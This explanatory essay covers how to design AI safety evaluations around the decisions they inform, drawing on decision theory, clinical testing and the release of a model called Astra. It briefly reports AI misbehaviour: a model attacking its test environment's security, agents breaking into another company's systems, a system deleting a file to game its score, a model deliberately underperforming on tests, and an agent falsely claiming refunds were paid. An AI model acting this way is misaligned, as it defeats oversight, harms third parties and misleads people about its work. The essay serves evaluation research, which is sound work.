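# Specifying the Decision a Safety Evaluation Informs Before Building It

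## Safety evaluations and the decisions they serve

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, or of a tool for understanding one, whose result someone offers as evidence about safety. AI developers run these tests on their own systems, and government institutes, universities and specialist testing organizations run them too. These outside groups publish a lot. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, drew on 449 outside reports from the previous three and a half years about frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

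Someone has to decide whether to act on the results of a safety evaluation. In decision-first evaluation design, before building a test, its designers write down the decision it will inform, the options open to whoever decides, and the result that would change the choice. The alternative is to test something that seems important, publish the scores and leave readers to work out what to do about them.

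### Three kinds of evaluation

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, defines safety evaluations as empirical assessments of whether an AI system has dangerous properties. This definition covers most of the field, but it leaves out tests of the tools researchers use to look inside a model, and people also rely on those tools for safety.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine abilities worth testing for, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, persuasion and the ability to tell a test from real use. In cybersecurity, evaluators often borrow from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players attack a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model passes if it submits that text. Evaluators want these tests to show the model's best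 performance, because a model that fails when prompted with little effort may succeed for a user who tries harder. They call drawing out that performance "elicitation".

An alignment audit investigates what a model tends to do with its abilities, such as whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals that no user gave it. Researchers call these tendencies propensities, as distinct from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the difference with a test item in which the model must choose between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 (expected value \$15) and a 1% chance of \$500 (expected value \$5). A model can calculate these values correctly and still take the certain \$10 because of a propensity to choose certainty. The paper also found that, among models with similar capabilities, differences in propensity predicted differences in task performance. OpenAI's *How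 we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways to measure propensities: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to provoke the behavior they fear.

Capability results determine how reliable an alignment audit needs to be. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of causing extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. A developer who wants to deploy such a model then needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that the model will behave well. A sloppy audit is less dangerous when the model is too weak to do much damage.

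An explanation metric measures how good an explanation of a model's behavior or internals is. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, which people then try to interpret. Researchers can score the autoencoder by how closely its features, added back together, reproduce the original activity. A high score describes the tool, and is evidence about safety only if the tool helps with a practical job (a downstream task), such as spotting users who intend harm.

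### Who decides, and between what

Six decisions account for most of the uses that developers, regulators and researchers have in mind for this evidence.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Main options |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training a model | The developer; in stricter proposals, an outside auditor or regulator too | Continue, pause, change the training method, train a weaker model |
| Use the model inside the company | The developer | Open use, use only in isolated and monitored settings, no use |
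| Release it | The developer | Release to everyone, release to selected users, hold it back |
| Add safeguards | The developer, or a company building a product on the model | Leave as is, train more refusals, monitor, remove tools or permissions |
| Impose a legal duty | Legislatures and regulators | Leave it to voluntary policy, require testing or disclosure, make development conditional on results |
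| Fund a research method | Research leads and grant-makers | Expand the work, keep it going, drop it |

OpenAI faced the first four within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, over a model called Astra. Under the company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on how it tests its strongest models and responds to the results, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule this out for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*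 (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

By September 1 the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model the Critical rating, judged its new safeguards good enough for release, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. The same document describes a two-week pause in some frontier training, prompted by an incident rather than a score: agents running a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

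Lawmakers have less precise options and act more slowly. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed rules that would halt development if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. The EU already has a law, the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing on the expert report of the same name.

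Decisions about research get less attention, though evaluations may change them most easily because no product launch depends on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those seen in training. The autoencoders underperformed, and the team gave work on them lower priority. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* bases its account of evaluations on decisions like this. In that account, capability tests establish which threats are possible, propensity tests help show how severe each one is, and funders and researchers then send scarce money and people where they will do the most good. On this view, an exaggerated result leaves research on some other threat unfunded.

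The people who run a test often have no say in the decision it informs. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish testing by the developer, research by outsiders with access to the model, and formal audits by an independent body. Of these groups, only the developer can stop a training run on its own authority. An outside tester who wants a result to affect a decision has to know what the developer or regulator could do with it.

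### One score, two decisions

OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Astra scored 100%.

Suppose a security team has to decide whether to keep a model in an isolated environment while harder tests run. A score near the benchmark's maximum is enough to justify isolation, because nobody knows how far the model's ability extends beyond what the benchmark can measure, and a few weeks of isolation is a small burden compared with the possible damage.

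The 100% score on ExploitBench was close to useless for deciding whether Astra was Critical. The threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, while ExploitBench uses known ones, which Astra might have seen in its training data. OpenAI shared that worry and built a second benchmark from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it turned previously unknown flaws into complete attacks. These findings match the wording of the threshold.

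The score also could not settle the question of release. OpenAI's published capability results for Astra were measured with special access meant for defensive security work, not on the version ordinary users would get. The release decision depended on how the model and its safeguards behaved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated setting where they could be tempted to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Releasing a model with a perfect ExploitBench score and a 56% rate of attacking its surroundings would be very different from releasing Astra, but the ExploitBench scores would not show that difference.

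*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) argues that the result of a product evaluation can justify fixing a flaw without showing how common the flaw is. It can also justify preferring one version to another without justifying the launch of either.

### Proxies and how they fail

ExploitBench is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual concern, which is real attackers damaging real systems. Nobody can measure that damage without letting it happen, so almost every safety evaluation relies on proxies.

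Barnett and Thiergart state that a low score on a proxy task should be reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could cause the harm another way, failing the proxy does not show that the model is safe. They think evaluators can sometimes defend this condition for human misuse, provided that the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend it for an AI system acting by itself, since such a system might find routes that no human would think of.

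Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of low validity. Several research groups have measured models' hacking ability with problems from CSAW, a student-style capture-the-flag contest. Some of those problems are general computer-science puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze stored in a machine-learning file, and a model can solve them without any skill that a security expert would call dangerous. Memorization also lowers validity. In one case the paper describes, a model passed by writing out a command and the answer it would have produced, without opening the file that held the answer.

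Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people or systems optimize for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy broke down when governments tried to use them to guide policy. AI systems provide unusually clear examples. Evaluators gave one system a debugging task and scored it on whether its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

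Poor construct validity is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law. The maze puzzle was a poor test of hacking from the start, before anyone had tried to do well on it. Under Goodhart's law, a test can start with good construct validity and lose it as developers train toward the score. Checking a test carefully at the start protects against poor initial validity but does little to prevent this later loss.

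### The decision-first thesis

The strong form of the thesis holds that, across a field, evaluations with no decision attached drift toward scores that are easy to improve and carry little information. The proposed explanation is that researchers earn credit for raising a score whether or not it means anything, and when nobody has to act on the score, nobody suffers the consequences of learning too late that it was uninformative. Evidence against this would include a family of metrics that stayed informative for years without serving any decision, or tests that drifted just as badly with a decision attached.

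The weak form of the claim is only that naming the decision before building a test makes the test more useful to the person who has to decide. This could be true even if no evaluation ever drifted.

In March 2025, Gekker and colleagues at the testing company Pattern Labs argued for the weak form in tests of dangerous capabilities. They call it "vital to specify which decisions hinge on these evaluations" before development begins, and they define an evaluation suite as a collection of tests designed to help with a specific decision about risk. In November 2026, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft made a similar argument for AI products, suggesting a written record that starts with the proposed action and its alternatives. Both papers are based on professional experience. Gekker and colleagues say that experiments to validate their guidelines would be valuable future work, and Palia and colleagues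 say that their record should remain a proposal until studies show that it changes tests or decisions.

Work on reporting has led to similar advice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing evaluations, would have authors state which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. *From More to Better* (2026), on experiments with digital products, recommends giving every metric a clear role in decisions without letting every metric decide a launch. For example, a test of one debugging skill may only help developers fix a weakness in a coding agent. That is sensible, but if any use at all counts as a decision, almost every evaluation informs one, and the strong form of the thesis has nothing left to explain. The thesis has content only if a decision means a choice between stated options that some result would change.

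A developer can name the decision without knowing which evaluation should inform it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) maps capability levels to the protections they call for, but the company writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has reached those levels.

Two objections to specifying the decision first are more fundamental. One is that attaching a decision to a score gives people, and perhaps the model under test, a new reason to game the score. The other is that some of the most useful measurements are made before anyone knows how they will be used.

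## How a decision determines what a test must show

Before building a test, evaluators can use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate what the test must show. Doctors have used this method since the 1970s to decide when to order a diagnostic test. The same calculation applies to deciding whether to release an AI model, although the numbers that go into it are harder to find.

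### From a choice to a threshold

Suppose a developer can release a trained model either as it is or with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The model is dangerous if releasing it without safeguards would lead to serious harm, and harmless otherwise. Each option has a loss in each of these two states, measured in whatever units the developer uses to compare harms with costs.

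| | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Release as is | 100 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 5 | 5 |

The safeguards cost 5 in either state and, to keep the example simple, remove all of the harm.

In practice, safety work does not always state the options. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) about whether its models could scheme, or pursue hidden goals of their own. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

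Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it as is has an expected loss of 100 × p, and releasing it with safeguards has an expected loss of 5. These losses are equal when p is 0.05, which is the action threshold. The developer should add safeguards only when p is above it.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an Institute of Medicine chapter for physicians, gives the general formula for the threshold as C/(C + B), where C is the loss from treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. In the example, C is 5 and B is 95 (the harm of 100 avoided, minus 5 for the safeguards), so the formula also gives 0.05. Many doctors say they would use a similarly low threshold when an allergy prevents the definitive test for a blood clot in the lungs, starting treatment at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot.

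The last input is the prior probability, which is how likely the developer thinks it is, before seeing the test result, that the model is dangerous. If it is 0.10, releasing the model as is has an expected loss of 10, so without a test the developer would add safeguards and lose 5.

### What a result is worth

A test result changes the probability of danger through Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

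odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the chance of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a harmless one. It depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it flags a dangerous model, and its specificity, which is the chance that it clears a harmless one.

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* put a price on such changes in belief. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract against sealed bids from its rivals. A clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. With that knowledge the company could bid just below it, or stay out if the bid was lower than its own costs. The most it should pay the clairvoyant is its expected profit with the information minus its expected profit without it. For a decision about losses, the equivalent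 is:

value of information = lowest expected loss without the test − expected loss when choosing after the result

Now suppose that safeguards are the best option before the test and after every possible result. The developer adds them whatever the test shows, so the expected loss with the test is the average of the expected losses from safeguards after each result, weighted by the probability of that result. That average equals the expected loss from safeguards before the test, because the probabilities of danger after the test average out to the prior. The difference between the two losses, which is the test's value for this choice, is therefore zero. The same proof works for any option and any number of results. A result that cannot change a choice has no value for that choice, however much it changes the developer's beliefs, but it may have value for another choice, such as how closely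 to monitor the model.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes patients with typical angina, a pattern of chest pain that indicates a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. A normal result on an exercise test lowers the chance to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment even when the chance of disease is much lower than 76%, so the test would not change their decision to treat.

### Two tests of the same model

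The developer can choose between two tests. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Test B has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 are dangerous. Test A flags 90 of the dangerous models and 180 of the harmless ones. The developer adds safeguards to these 270 models, for a loss of 1,350. Test A clears the other 730, of which 10 (1.4%) are dangerous. That rate is well below the threshold, so the developer releases the 730 as they are and loses 1,000 from the 10 dangerous ones. The total loss is 2,350, or 2.35 per model, compared with 5 per model without a test.

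Test B flags 50 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones. It clears 905, including the other 50 dangerous models, so a cleared model still has a 5.5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing the 905 without safeguards would cause 5,000 in harm, while safeguards for all of them would cost 4,525. The developer should therefore add safeguards to all 1,000 models, as it would have done without Test B.

| | Test A | Test B |
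|---|---|---|
| Correct results overall | 81% | 90.5% |
| Probability of danger after a positive result | 0.333 | 0.526 |
| Probability of danger after a negative result | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Best choice after a positive result | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| Best choice after a negative result | Release as is | Add safeguards |
| Expected loss | 2.35 | 5 |
| Value of the test | 2.65 | 0 |

With a perfect test, the only loss would come from applying safeguards to the 100 dangerous models, for an expected loss of 0.5. That test would be worth 4.5, so Test A provides 59% of the maximum possible value.

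Test B is more accurate because most of the models are harmless and it rarely flags a harmless one. A test that called every model harmless would be 90% accurate. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but here overlooking a danger is 95 units worse than the right choice, and adding needless safeguards is 5 units worse. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this equal weighting treats a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three, where more than half of the papers used it.

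More sophisticated metrics do not necessarily fix this. Expected calibration error, for example, measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this metric does not consistently rank models by their usefulness for yes-or-no decisions, whatever one assumes about how bad each of the two mistakes is.

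### When the model hides its ability

Test A is useful because its negative results are trustworthy, and that depends on its sensitivity. If the sensitivity is s, the specificity stays at 0.80, and the developer releases every cleared model as is, the expected loss is 10.9 − 9.5s, so the test is worth 9.5s − 5.9. This value is 2.65 when s is 0.90 and falls to zero when s is about 0.62. At lower sensitivities, a cleared model has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should add safeguards whatever the result.

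A model that hides its ability during the test could push the sensitivity that low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system that recognizes a hacking test and deliberately does badly on it. Models now often recognize tests. Weak elicitation can have the same effect without any deception. In one benchmark the paper discusses, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. With better software tools, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them given several.

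If the developer knows that sensitivity has fallen to 0.50, it ignores the test and its expected loss is 5, as before. If it still believes that sensitivity is 0.90, it goes on releasing cleared models without safeguards and its expected loss rises to 6.15, which is worse than if it had no test.

Evaluators therefore need to measure sensitivity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends running the procedure on a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and counting how often the procedure reveals it. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such models but almost none report the rate. Even a reported rate would overstate the procedure's sensitivity on the new model if the reference model cooperates with the test and the new model does not.

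### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Rule-out evidence is strong enough to conclude that a danger is absent, and rule-in evidence is strong enough to conclude that it is present. The decision determines how strong each must be. In the example, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9 and the threshold odds are 1 to 19, so a negative result must cut the odds by a factor of at least 19/9, or about 2.1, to rule out the danger. Test A's negative result is sufficient because it cuts the odds by a factor of 8, while Test B's falls slightly short at 1.9.

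Test B is better at ruling danger in. Its positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while Test A's multiplies them by 4.5. This makes no difference at a prior of 0.10, because the developer already plans to add safeguards and a positive result would not change that. At a prior of 0.01, the developer would release the model as is, and only a positive result could change that. Test A's positive result raises the probability of danger to 4.3%, which is below the threshold, while Test B's raises it to 9.2%, which is above it. At this prior, Test B is worth 0.23 and Test A is worth nothing.

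Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this into a rule for doctors. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease for each test. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and the test is worth doing only between the two. If running the test carries no risk or expense, Test A is useful for priors from about 1.2% to 30%, and Test B for priors from about 0.5% to 9%. Pauker and Kassirer also counted the risks of the test itself, which narrow the range.

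These calculations help with a disagreement over what dangerous-capability tests can show. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of proposals for AI treaties, cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may be unable to help a novice build a bioweapon. Barnett and Thiergart disagree that failure suggests safety. They argue that success proves a model can do at least what was tested, but that failure is weak evidence of inability, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have seen the model's best performance.

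The disagreement is about sensitivity. Righetti's inference holds if nearly every model able to help build a bioweapon would also pass the biology test. That is plausible when the test is much easier than the real task and the evaluators have tried hard to get good performance. It is much less plausible for a model that has an incentive to fail. But many harmless models will also pass an easy test, and their developers will then be unable, as OpenAI was with Astra in August 2026, to rule out a danger that nobody has shown to exist.

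A test that is equally likely to flag dangerous and harmless models provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. If it flags 90% of each, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of danger doesn't change. Kaur applies this to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns in a row cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6. Both attacks have the same 90% success rate against unsafe models, so reporting that rate alone would hide the difference.

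### How many runs are enough

Many evaluations run a model hundreds of times and count the failures. The number of runs they need depends on the highest failure rate acceptable for the decision. If the true rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f) to the power n. For a rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 runs. A model that gets through 300 runs without a failure therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

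Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting operations with no complications estimate the upper limit of the complication rate as 3 divided by the number of cases, as long as there are more than 30. By this rule, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. A limit of 1% may be fine if the failure is only a nuisance, but if a model handles a million requests a day like those tested, that limit allows up to 10,000 failures daily.

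The 95% level is a convention that doesn't follow from the developer's decision. Kaur instead derives the number of runs from the losses and the prior. In the example, a clean result has to cut the odds of danger by a factor of 2.1. If a dangerous model fails in 1% of runs and an acceptable one in 0.5%, that takes 149 clean runs. If the harm is 1,000 rather than 100, it takes 615 clean runs. If both failure rates are a hundred times lower, these numbers rise to about 15,000 and 62,000.

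If a model fails once in 520 runs, that is still evidence for a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate, because a model with the 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times.

All of these numbers are valid only if the runs are independent, but test prompts often come in families written from the same template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a set of prompts carries about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. By that estimate, 300 prompts count as roughly 88, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to more than 3%. Similarly, a hundred attempts by one expert count as a single trial if the expert adapts each attempt to the last.

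The limit also applies only to the kinds of situation in the sample. Three hundred clean runs in English put no limit on failures in Swahili unless there is reason to think the model behaves similarly in both languages. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

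### Disputed losses, unknown priors and several deciders

The figure of 100 for the harm of releasing a dangerous model is an assumption, and much of the disagreement about it is about values. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that a patient who minds the harms of a treatment twice as much as the doctor assumed should have twice the threshold for accepting it. People who disagree about losses can still agree about a test. With a prior of 0.10 and a loss of 5 from safeguards, Test A can change the choice for any harm between 15 and 365. It is worth 3.15 if the harm is 50 and 1.65 if the harm is 200. If the harm is 1,000, it is worth nothing, and a test with the same specificity would need a sensitivity above 96% to be worth anything. Flores and colleagues suggest scoring a classifier over the range of thresholds that experts consider plausible,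 for example 5% to 20% for some medical decisions. Safety evaluators could do the same instead of defending a single estimate of the harm.

The prior is harder to estimate. Doctors can start from the share of similar patients who turned out to have the disease, yet *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* still calls their estimates "largely guesswork". Evaluators have no comparable population of catastrophically dangerous AI models to count. The guess can matter a great deal, since Test B has some value at a prior of 8% and none at 10%.

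Using the most cautious number can also lead to a bad decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% limits and priors meant to assume nothing can produce poor results in decision calculations. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit is 1%, but two standard priors of this kind give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. A developer that enters 1% as its best estimate could pay for safeguards that its evidence does not justify. Evaluators can avoid choosing a prior for everyone by publishing the range of priors over which their result would change the decision.

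The example also assumes a single decision-maker. Suppose the company would bear only 10 of the harm, while a regulator puts the harm to the public at 1,000. The company's threshold is then 0.50, so it would release the model as is even after a positive result on Test A. The regulator's is 0.005, so it would require safeguards even after a negative result. Test A is therefore worthless to both, and they disagree whatever the result. A test with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.90 would be just good enough for them to agree on what to do after either result.

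When no test that good is available, the company and the regulator have to negotiate a threshold. Gekker and colleagues want the two sides to settle it while the test is being designed, because they consider disagreements at that stage far less harmful than disputes over the final assessment. After the test is scored, each side knows which threshold would produce the outcome it wants.

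## The steps from a decision to a finished evaluation

The developer in the previous section could choose between two finished tests, but someone has to design such tests first. Gekker and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from the decision. Evaluators define the decision process, choose the threats, identify the critical capabilities, set thresholds for them, and only then build tests.

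The paper follows one invented case through these steps. An authority must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The authority fears the system could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

### Defining the decision process

The evaluators first ask the authority whether its decision will rest on the test result alone, and whether experts will interpret that result or a system will automatically convert it into a verdict. In the example, experts will analyze the results before anyone decides, and the authority cares only about the next year and its own state.

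These answers already rule out some tests. If the state has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to test whether the model can help attack one. Tests against security products that no operator will install within the year are also unnecessary. The answers also affect the form of the result, because experts can interpret a detailed log of partial successes but an automatic rule needs one clear score.

The evaluators' work can go to waste if the decision changes after they have built the tests. For example, if the authority extends its approval from one year to five, evidence about this year's security products no longer covers the whole period.

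### Choosing the threats

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and with what help from an AI system. A risk scenario adds details such as the target and the time frame. In one of the paper's scenarios, a talented developer uses language models to write advanced ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals. In the infrastructure case, the authority includes every sector but only one kind of attacker, a software developer who works for the operator, so tests of breaking into the network from outside are irrelevant.

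Threats left off the list at this stage are hard to notice later, because no test will produce a worrying score for them. Gekker and colleagues concede that evaluators often cannot list every threat in advance, and recommend revising the list while building the tests. In the example, a good result would show only that the model gives insiders little help. The authority would still not know how much the model helps outside criminals, or whether an AI system could attack on its own.

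### Identifying the critical capabilities

Next, the evaluators work out what the attacker would need from the model. They prioritize abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of an attack, or let attackers operate on a much larger scale.

Developers at a power company can already program and know roughly how its systems work, so the evaluation doesn't need to test general coding, basic infrastructure knowledge, or researching a target from public sources. The skill chosen for testing is lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a network to other, more important ones while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

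Evaluators can define a capability too broadly or too narrowly. For example, they could treat finding software flaws as one ability or as a separate ability for each type of flaw. A single overall score might hide a model's strength in the one type that matters, while a test of one type gives little information about the others.

### Setting the thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires some action. Evaluators can derive it from a level of risk the decision-maker finds unacceptable, or from what attackers can already do without the model.

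In the example, malicious code that basic security software catches would probably do no damage on a monitored network, so evaluators also drop tests of writing such code. The threshold is code that, 10% of the time, moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. Evaluators can test the code against the security products that infrastructure operators in the state must use.

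Gekker and colleagues have three requirements for a threshold:

1. Evaluators can measure it reasonably easily.
2. It corresponds closely to the threat, so that there is a good reason to think a model above the threshold makes the attack more likely.
3. Experts who look at the results can agree on whether the model has crossed it.

They call the third requirement crucial, and because of it they want everyone to agree on the threshold during design rather than argue about it after the test. They also recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. Experts can check whether code wiped a server, but they can only estimate how likely an attack on the power grid has become.

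The 10% threshold is a working assumption, and it is ambiguous unless it specifies how many attempts the attacker gets. If an insider can try ten times and the attempts are independent, a 10% success rate per attempt gives about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts the security team, the chance stays close to 10%. It takes 29 runs without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, but the procedure leaves the number of runs to the wider risk assessment.

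### Building the tests

The evaluators write tasks only at this point. They need some at the threshold and some just below it, so that they can see when a model is approaching the threshold. Tests should also overlap, because a strong model can fail a single task for some incidental reason and a weak one can pass one by luck. If a task resembles one in the model's training data, recognizing the resemblance should be harder than solving the new task, though this is difficult to check.

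The threat model determines how to score the tasks. If the threat is an AI system acting alone, it makes sense to give credit only for a complete attack. Partial credit matters more when the attacker is human, because the person may be able to do the remaining steps. The infrastructure case involves a human insider, so an all-or-nothing score could make a model that helps with some of the steps look harmless.

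The decision also determines which risk to measure. Gekker and colleagues distinguish the direct risk from a system, the increase in risk over what existing technology already allows, and the risk that remains if nobody bypasses the safeguards. An authority that wants to know whether a model gives insiders anything new needs to compare it with the tools they already have, because a test of the model alone would not show the difference.

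A good plan can still lead to bad tests. Evaluators often cut off the model's internet access for safety, although real attackers have it. Some measure difficulty by how long human teams needed, but certain code-breaking puzzles take a long time only because a computer has to try many keys. Small changes, such as a different coding style, can greatly change a model's success rate. Even with good tasks, evaluators have to interpret the score, because whether a model that solves 5% of them is dangerous depends on the threat.

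### What kind of question the test answers

Palia and colleagues recommend that evaluators state, before designing a test, whether they want to discover failures, compare systems, check a fix or estimate how common a failure is, because each purpose needs a different design. The procedure for the infrastructure case leaves this choice implicit.

| Purpose | What the test needs | What the result can justify |
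|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A search for failures, using whatever attacks seem likely to work | Repairing or restricting the product |
| Comparison | The same tasks and procedure for each version | Preferring one version |
| Checking a fix | Tasks that follow the route by which the failure occurred | Keeping or restoring the fix |
| Estimating prevalence | A sample from a defined population of uses, with a known total | Predicting how often the failure will occur |

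Tests that look for failures and tests that measure how often failures occur are easy to confuse because both can produce a percentage. Suppose testers write 200 messages designed to trick a customer-service agent into paying improper refunds, and 40 of them work. The company has good reason to close the loophole immediately, but it shouldn't expect improper refunds in 20% of real conversations, because the testers chose messages they thought would work. If one real conversation in 10,000 resembles those messages, and the agent is tricked by 20% of them, the rate is one in 50,000. It could be far higher if someone posts the trick online.

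To estimate the rate, the company would need a representative sample of conversations and a way to verify their outcomes. An agent can say it has issued a refund when no money has moved, so the evaluators have to check the account records.

For some harms, how often a model fails hardly matters. Palia and colleagues argue that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, since a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

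### Keeping a record of the decision

The written record that Palia and colleagues propose has six steps, which a team completes as it works on a decision about a product:

1. State the proposed action, the alternatives and the exact claim that would justify the action.
2. Describe the harm, who would suffer it, how it could happen, and the version of the product in question.
3. State the purpose of the test, then design and run it.
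4. Classify the evidence as supporting, partly supporting, not supporting, contradicting or indeterminate, and write down the narrowest claim it supports.
5. Have an independent or cross-functional reviewer challenge that interpretation.
6. Record the decision, who accepted the remaining uncertainty, and what changes would reopen the question.

The paper also matches types of finding to possible actions. After a verified severe failure, a company might repair the flaw, restrict the feature or delay the launch. If the tested version differs substantially from the product, the company has to explain why the result carries over, retest the parts that changed, or limit its claim to the tested version. If the evidence is indeterminate, the team can record "insufficient evidence" as the outcome. These are illustrations, since the right action depends on the product and the harm.

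The record is useful where the infrastructure procedure is weakest, which is when no threshold is defensible. Gekker and colleagues assume that evaluators can find a threshold experts will accept. Palia and colleagues allow for cases where none can be defended, and warn against inventing one from a score. In those cases, a named person has to accept the uncertainty openly.

*Evaluation Cards* gives the decision much less prominence. Naming the decisions and actions linked to the results is one item in its long checklist, which is based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Evaluators may complete this item in their final report, when they already know the scores, and an answer written then cannot show that the decision guided the design. Another item is to register the design publicly before building the evaluation, which would show that it did.

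The project's online platform, which covers 635 benchmarks, has fields for a benchmark's goal and intended audience but no separate field for a decision. Its field for a link to an advance registration is empty for every benchmark. The empty field is only weak evidence that evaluators don't plan ahead, because the platform draws mostly on published material and would not include a plan that a company kept private.

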